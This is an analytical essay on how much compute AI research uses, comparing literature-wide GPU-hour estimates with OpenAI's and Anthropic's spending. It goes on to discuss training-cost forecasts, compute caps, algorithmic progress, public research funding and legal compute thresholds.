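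The highest case, 15 billion GPU-hours, seems far too high for published research, given the world's supply of AI chips. Stanford HAI estimates that global AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to 17.1 million H100-equivalents. If it reached that level at the end of 2025, it averaged about 3 million during 2024, enough for 26 billion H100-hours that year. If the average GPU in the literature was a third as fast as an H100, the central estimate would use about 1% of this capacity and the highest case 19%, which is a larger share than OpenAI used for all purposes at the end of 2025.

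### Comparison with OpenAI's research bill

OpenAI spent an estimated $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, about 2.7 times the central estimate for the literature. But the estimate for the literature ranges from $210 million to $17 billion, so the literature may have cost much more than OpenAI's compute. If the errors are log-normal, there is about a three in four chance that it cost less than OpenAI's.

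The comparison also mixes different kinds of price. OpenAI bought compute in bulk, while the estimate for the literature uses a mix of public prices and includes many older chips. At $2.12 an hour, the midpoint of the price range that Denain and Wu used for most training, OpenAI's $5 billion would buy about 2.4 billion H100-hours. The central estimate for the literature is equivalent to 250 million H100-hours, about a tenth as many. Renting OpenAI's 2.4 billion hours from AWS on demand would cost about $16 billion.

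Electricity use can be compared without relying on prices. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI disclosed that it used 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023 and 0.6 at the end of 2024. If capacity grew steadily and ran at full power, OpenAI used about 3.2 billion kWh during 2024, including electricity for answering users. The study of small models on H100s uses a figure of 0.84 kWh per GPU-hour, which covers the chip, the rest of the machine and the data centre. At that rate, the central estimate for the literature is about 630 million kWh, or a fifth of OpenAI's total. Older GPUs often draw less power, so the real share may be smaller.

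These comparisons suggest that one company's research may use as much compute as the whole field's published work, or several times more. They don't show how much companies use compared with universities, because both totals include some company research. Stanford HAI attributes 11.5% of AI publications with known affiliations to industry, and the published work includes OpenAI's own papers. The comparisons also don't show which spending produced more knowledge, because OpenAI's bill includes work that it never published and that other researchers can't use.

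## What can such estimates support in forecasting and policy?

An estimate that may be nine times too high or too low can still show how fast research compute is growing, or whether a legal limit would affect most projects. It is much less useful for setting a budget.

### Level and growth

Suppose an estimator's totals are always three times too high. If researchers really used 100 million GPU-hours one year and 200 million the next, the estimates are 300 million and 600 million. Both totals are wrong, but the growth rate is right. In general,

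measured growth = true growth × (error factor in the second year / error factor in the first year).

If the estimates are too high by the same factor throughout, the error cancels out when calculating growth. If that factor rises from 3 to 4.5 while actual use doubles, the estimates triple.

Improvements in reporting cause this kind of changing error and make growth look too fast. Unreported work can have the opposite effect. The final runs of Olmo 3 took about 1.5 times as many GPU-hours as those of its predecessor, but the whole project took about five times as many, so an estimate based only on the final runs would have understated the growth.

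A forecaster can rely on a growth rate only if the reporting rate, utilisation and the share of unreported work have stayed about the same, or if the estimates correct for any changes.

### A forecast from 2023

Many forecasts predict when something will pass a fixed amount, so they need a starting level as well as a growth rate. In Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), Ben Cottier predicted when the compute for the most expensive training run would cost more than $233 billion, about 1% of US GDP in 2021.

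Cottier estimated the cost of 124 systems from 2009 to 2022, assuming that chips last two years and run at 35% utilisation. Costs grew about threefold a year (0.49 orders of magnitude). Continuing that trend from the most expensive system in the data, at $3.27 million, gave a date of 2032.

Cottier's best guess was different. The costs of the largest systems had grown more slowly, and he expected spending to slow down further. Partly by intuition, he chose a starting cost of $380 million in 2025 (90% interval $55 million to $1.5 billion) and growth of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year (0.1 to 0.3), or about 1.6-fold. The time to the threshold is then

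log10($233 billion / $380 million) / 0.2 ≈ 14 years.

This gave a date of 2040, with a 90% interval from 2033 to 2062. The table shows the date recalculated for different inputs, counting from the end of 2025. The last column uses the 2.4-fold annual growth that Cottier and colleagues found in their 2024 study of training costs.

| Starting cost | 1.26-fold growth a year | 1.58-fold | 2-fold | 2.4-fold |
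|---|---|---|---|---|
| $55 million | 2062 | 2044 | 2038 | 2036 |
| $380 million | 2054 | 2040 | 2035 | 2033 |
| $1.5 billion | 2048 | 2037 | 2033 | 2032 |

At Cottier's central growth rate of 0.2 orders of magnitude per year, a tenfold error in the starting cost would move the projected date by only five years. Halving that rate to 0.1 would delay the date by 14 years.

The forecast's starting cost has held up well. Epoch AI's later figures for GPT-4.5, which came out in early 2025, imply that its final training run cost about $390 million. Grok 4 probably cost more, at about $450 million when measured by the cost of owning the chips, as in Cottier's forecast. This estimate is half the roughly $910 million it would cost to rent Grok 4's estimated 430 million H100-hours at $2.12 an hour, because ownership costs were about half of cloud costs on average in the 2024 study.

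It is harder to judge whether Cottier's growth rate of 1.6-fold a year was right. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. Both rates are far above Cottier's, but they cover all of the companies' computing, including answering customers' queries.

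Single training runs have grown much less. At 40% utilisation and the October 2026 transaction price of $2.74 per H100-hour, 10^26 FLOP costs about $190 million, so most Claude models released in 2026 cost less than that to train. In the discussion started by backslashN, Nesov guesses that Anthropic will start a larger run, of about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, in January 2027. That would cost about $2.9 billion at the same price, although newer chips may reduce the cost. Forecasts of the most expensive run and of total research spending now need separate growth rates.

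### Would a compute cap stop research?

A compute cap could limit the total operations a researcher uses or the speed of the hardware. Barnett looked at how much past research each kind would have prevented. His example of a cap on operations is a budget of 10^21 FLOP a month, which a government could enforce through a central cloud or counters built into the chips. A cap on hardware might be 5,000 TFLOP/s, the speed of about five H100s or 16 A100s, and would require a registry of chips and a way to check their locations.

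Barnett used his compute estimates for the 36 pre-training techniques in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 to count how many would have been possible under a given cap. Some of the estimates rest on figures from the researchers themselves. He found that about half of the techniques would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. He also calculated the peak speed of the hardware in each paper, and found that about half would have been possible under a cap of eight H100s.

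These caps are very strict. Training GPT-2 took roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP, which would cost about $3,800 on rented H100s today. The next table gives results recalculated from the list in Barnett's appendix and shows how much they depend on missing information.

| Cap and assumption | Techniques allowed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^21 FLOP, compute as reported | 21 of 36 | 58% |
| 2 × 10^21 FLOP, true compute 2.5 times as high | 17 of 36 | 47% |
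| 2 × 10^21 FLOP, true compute 10 times as high | 15 of 36 | 42% |
| 8 H100s, only techniques with known hardware | 13 of 23 | 57% |
| 8 H100s, all techniques | 13 to 17 of 36 | 36–47% |
| Both caps together | about 13 of 36 | 36% |

Barnett warns that the papers leave out failed and exploratory experiments, so his figures are lower bounds on the compute used. This omission matters little, because the techniques differ so much in compute that multiplying all the figures by ten moves only six of them above the cap.

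The missing hardware data matter more. Barnett had no hardware figure for 13 techniques, and the published "half" holds only if we leave those out. They aren't a random selection, because nine of them used at least 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP. That much compute would take eight H100s about eight months or more, so the researchers almost certainly had more hardware than eight H100s. If we count those nine as blocked, the share allowed falls below half.

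Another nine techniques count as using "negligible" compute. Most of these are ways to do the same calculation faster or on more chips, and researchers can test them in short runs without training a whole model. But some of those runs need a huge cluster. PTD-P, for example, used hardware as fast as 1,536 A100s. One hour on that hardware at 40% utilisation uses 6.9 × 10^20 FLOP, a third of the GPT-2 cap. A cap on operations might therefore block a few of these techniques too, and a cap of eight H100s would block most of them. Many would also be pointless under a hardware cap, since their purpose is to coordinate large numbers of chips.

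Other weaknesses could bias the result in either direction. The study excludes reinforcement learning, secret techniques at companies such as OpenAI, and later work that tested the techniques at larger scale. Five of the 17 techniques in DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek itself, perhaps because developers tend to cite their own work. On the other hand, researchers under a cap would probably run smaller experiments and stop bad ones sooner, so they probably used more compute in the past than they needed.

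Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls on chips probably won't slow it much in rival countries. But the compute used for new techniques, excluding those that used negligible compute, grew 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). If that continues, the median will reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and a cap at that level might start to have an effect. Incomplete reporting doesn't distort the growth rate as long as the unreported share is stable, but if that share has been rising, as it did at the Allen Institute, true growth was faster.

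### Techniques that need scale

A count of techniques gives each one equal weight. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each technique improved efficiency and found that two accounted for most of the progress.

An earlier study estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance fell by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce this reduction by training small models with and without various improvements. Together, the improvements they tested reduced compute by less than a factor of ten, and most reduced it by less than a factor of two individually.

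They then trained models of different sizes to see whether the gains grew with scale. The gains did grow for the switch from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to Transformers. The Transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute of a large 2023 model, gives a 352-fold gain.

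The other important change was in how developers divide compute between the size of the model and the amount of data. An influential rule from 2020, known as Kaplan scaling, put too much of it into model size. The "Chinchilla" rule of 2022 corrected this and, at the 2023 scale, made training 3.7 times as efficient. Improvements that work equally well at any scale added a factor of 2.6:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400.

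The published total gain is 3,360-fold. Because the individual gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare them on a logarithmic scale, where the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of the total. For someone training with only 10^16 FLOP, progress over the period may have been 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement Moore's law gives over ten years.

The extrapolation is the weak point. The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters and would have taken about 10^17 FLOP to train at the usual 20 tokens per parameter. The 352-fold gain applies to models with about 130,000 times as much compute. Over that range, a small error in the slope would greatly change the estimated gain. LSTMs might also have scaled better with more careful tuning. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than the original 22,000, a gap that better data or untested techniques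 might explain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* still considers the study good evidence that scale-dependent techniques are very important.

The study also complicates forecasts of algorithmic progress. A series of ever larger modern models becomes about 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but it is always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so the growth rate by that comparison is zero. Forecasters therefore have to state which older technique they use for comparison.

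### Do the two studies conflict?

Barnett expects compute caps to have little effect on algorithmic progress, while Gundlach and colleagues think they could slow it substantially. Their data are mostly compatible, though, because Barnett measures how much compute it takes to invent a technique, and Gundlach and colleagues measure how much people gain from using it.

In Barnett's data, the original Transformer paper used 4 × 10^19 FLOP on eight GPUs, well below both caps, so researchers could still have invented the Transformer. But if the GPT-2 cap had also applied to everyone who used the Transformer later, nobody could have trained a model large enough to get the full 352-fold gain. The Chinchilla paper used about 10^23 FLOP, 50 times that cap, so it would have been impossible in its original form.

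The studies also count different things as progress. Thirteen of Barnett's 36 techniques perform mathematically equivalent calculations more efficiently. They save time or memory, or make larger clusters practical, but they mostly don't improve performance per FLOP, which is what Gundlach and colleagues measured. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* explains that such work is easy to overlook because engineers may need many improvements just to keep utilisation steady as chips get faster and clusters grow. From the outside, it looks as if the company only bought more compute.

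The one real disagreement is about whether researchers can recognise a good idea in small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues argue that the most valuable techniques may look unimpressive until someone tries them at scale. The Kaplan scaling law supports this, since later work attributed its error partly to the small size of the models tested. The Transformer is a counterexample, because it beat its rivals in a cheap experiment. Two cases aren't enough to tell which is more typical.

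Recent events don't settle the question either. Anthropic's models improved in 2026 although most of them used less than 10^26 FLOP, and the company attributes much of the improvement to better algorithms. But its total compute spending was growing fourfold a year, and some of that paid for the experiments that produced those algorithms. A cap on the company's total compute might have slowed this research considerably, even though a cap on single training runs would not have affected it.

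backslashN considers the 10^26 figure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because a small, unmonitored cluster may soon be enough for a dangerous model. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute dangerous abilities require. If Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and algorithms have since become three times as efficient, a rival would still need 10^26 to match it.

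### How a funder could use the total

A government that wants to provide compute for universities could start with the estimate of 750 million GPU-hours for the 2024 literature. If its universities accounted for a tenth of that, they would use 75 million GPU-hours a year, enough to keep about 8,600 GPUs running continuously. At $2.50 an hour, renting them would cost about $190 million, with a range from $21 million to $1.7 billion.

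The calculation is most useful for checking whether a proposed budget is large or small compared with what researchers already use. The range is too wide for a finance ministry to set a budget from it.

*NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched a $100 million programme for regional AI computing in August 2026, initially with ten hubs. According to NSF, the hubs are partnerships with state and local governments and others, and researchers, students and teachers will be able to use them. At $2.74 an hour, $100 million would buy about 36 million H100-hours. That is 15% of the 250 million H100-hours estimated for all AI papers in 2024, or enough for about 3,100 projects that each use four GPUs for 123 days. The programme will provide fewer hours if the money also has to pay for staff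 and buildings.

NSF is also setting up an operations centre for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared pool of computing and data for researchers. The University of California San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin will run the centre, according to *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource* (Jamison, 2026). The centre is meant to help more researchers get access to computing power (Kelley, 2026, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*).

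A much larger sum is going to the Genesis Mission, a programme led by the Energy Department that uses AI to speed up scientific research. Federal agencies have committed over $5 billion to it for 278 projects, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). That averages about $18 million per project, but the total isn't a computing budget, and much of the research is in other sciences. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) also reports that total federal research funding is set to fall in 2027.

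### Demand that past use doesn't show

Past use also understates how much compute researchers want, because they avoid projects they can't afford. Suppose 100 groups each use 5,000 GPU-hours a year, and 20 of them would like to do another project that needs 50,000. Recorded use would be 500,000 GPU-hours, but the groups would use 1.5 million if they could, so a cluster built to match the records would provide only a third of that.

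The best direct evidence on this comes from *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed US researchers in 2022 and received 533 full or partial responses from a list of about 31,000 people. Compute was not the main problem for most respondents. If their budget doubled, 52% would first hire people and only about a fifth would first buy compute. They also rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute.

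In the previous two years, 76% of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project because they didn't have enough compute. When asked about rejecting projects for that reason, 43% said they never had, which suggests that more than half had. One respondent avoided the problem by "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked", and said there were several lifetimes' worth of them. A funder can't see the demand for compute from the ideas this researcher passed over, but the loss may be small if the alternatives are equally good.

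The survey is a poor guide to demand for compute today. Researchers answered it a few months before ChatGPT came out, and language models have since become much more central to the field. People who had already left academia for better access to compute may also be missing from the academic responses.

Researchers in universities and companies reported similar GPU-hours for their most compute-intensive projects, but Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that academics may use cheaper, slower chips. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined the hardware in 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021 and found that teams with industry members used hardware five times as powerful as other teams did. Similar GPU-hours are consistent with this gap because an hour on an old GPU counts the same as an hour on a new one, so a funder who plans in GPU-hours should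 specify the chip.

Besiroglu and colleagues also show how academics adapted. In the early 2010s, academic laboratories produced about 65% of the notable models that used the most compute for their time, but by the early 2020s they produced about 10%. Many researchers turned to models that companies had already trained. NeurIPS papers that used or studied Google's BERT and its variants more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65 papers. These projects need little compute, so the shift reduces recorded use even if the researchers would rather have trained their own models.

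Demand can also be too high if compute is free. Someone who pays nothing for a GPU-hour may request it for an experiment that isn't worth $2.74. When Gelles and colleagues asked which kinds of government support would be useful, 325 respondents chose grants and 268 chose compute. Grants would let researchers decide whether compute is the best use of the money. The survey also found that people who used the most compute worried most about getting enough, so they might be the first to apply for a public cluster. Free access for everyone could then widen the gap between heavy and light users.

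### Does more compute produce better research?

A funder would also want to know what the extra compute would achieve. Chen and colleagues compared the hardware reported in language-processing papers with the papers' citations and awards. The 20% of papers with the most hardware had most of the total hardware capability but only 27–32% of the citations and 20–33% of the awards.

After adjusting for topic, year and conference, papers with ten times the hardware ranked 3.5 percentile points higher in citations among papers on the same topic from the same year. A group that used 40 A100s instead of four for 123 days would need about 106,000 more GPU-hours, which would cost about $158,000 at Akash's average price of $1.49 per GPU-hour.

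The comparison doesn't show what would happen if a funder gave a group more GPUs, although it makes that look like a poor investment. The study includes only papers that leading conferences accepted, so it leaves out projects that researchers couldn't start or finish. Groups with more hardware may also differ in other ways, and citations are a rough measure of value. The result is still a reason to doubt that more hardware would help every group equally, and to give large allocations to projects that clearly need them.

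### What the law makes developers disclose

Laws that use compute thresholds apply to very large models. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the US AI Diffusion Framework, which the government dropped in 2025, used a threshold of 10^26, as Kumar and Manning describe. California's SB 53, a law on the safety of frontier models, also uses 10^26.

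The public learns very little about compute from these thresholds. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training compute for regulators, but not to publish it. An outsider who learns that a model's training compute is above 10^25 FLOP has only a lower bound. Even if the outsider knows it is between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, training the model on H100s could cost anywhere from about $19 million to $190 million.

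Companies also choose to keep compute figures secret. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that laboratories usually do this for competitive reasons and that disclosure had a downside for Anthropic, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs could miss capable models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering it to 10^25 FLOPs for large developers, although it expects this to affect its own models more than most.

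The legal definition of training compute is another problem. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training took 90–99% of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *three issues undermining compute based ai policies*. Developers now also use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which the rules often don't count. This later work can greatly affect a model's abilities. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after pre-training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities.

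Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommended that regulators update compute thresholds over time and combine them with other measures. Some recent proposals would go further and reveal how companies divide their compute. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic lists compute allocation as one of three measures it has started to report and plans to let outside evaluators check. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, call for regular disclosures from AI companies and an independent auditor. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for research that makes AI more capable, 4% for other research and 19% for serving customers.

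Audited figures like these would replace much of the guesswork about company research budgets. But they would cover whole companies, so they wouldn't show how much of the research ended up in papers.

Ordinary papers use far less compute than any of these thresholds. The central estimate of 3,000 GPU-hours per paper is about 10^21 FLOP on A100s at 30% utilisation, or one ten-thousandth of the EU's threshold of 10^25. Even the most compute-intensive of Barnett's 36 techniques took 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, about 4% of that threshold. The thresholds also apply to individual models rather than projects, so a laboratory could use 10^25 FLOP in total by training 100 separate models with 10^23 FLOP each, and none of them would come close to the EU threshold. The AI Act also exempts models built solely for scientific research, which would exclude many academic models regardless of how much compute they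 used.
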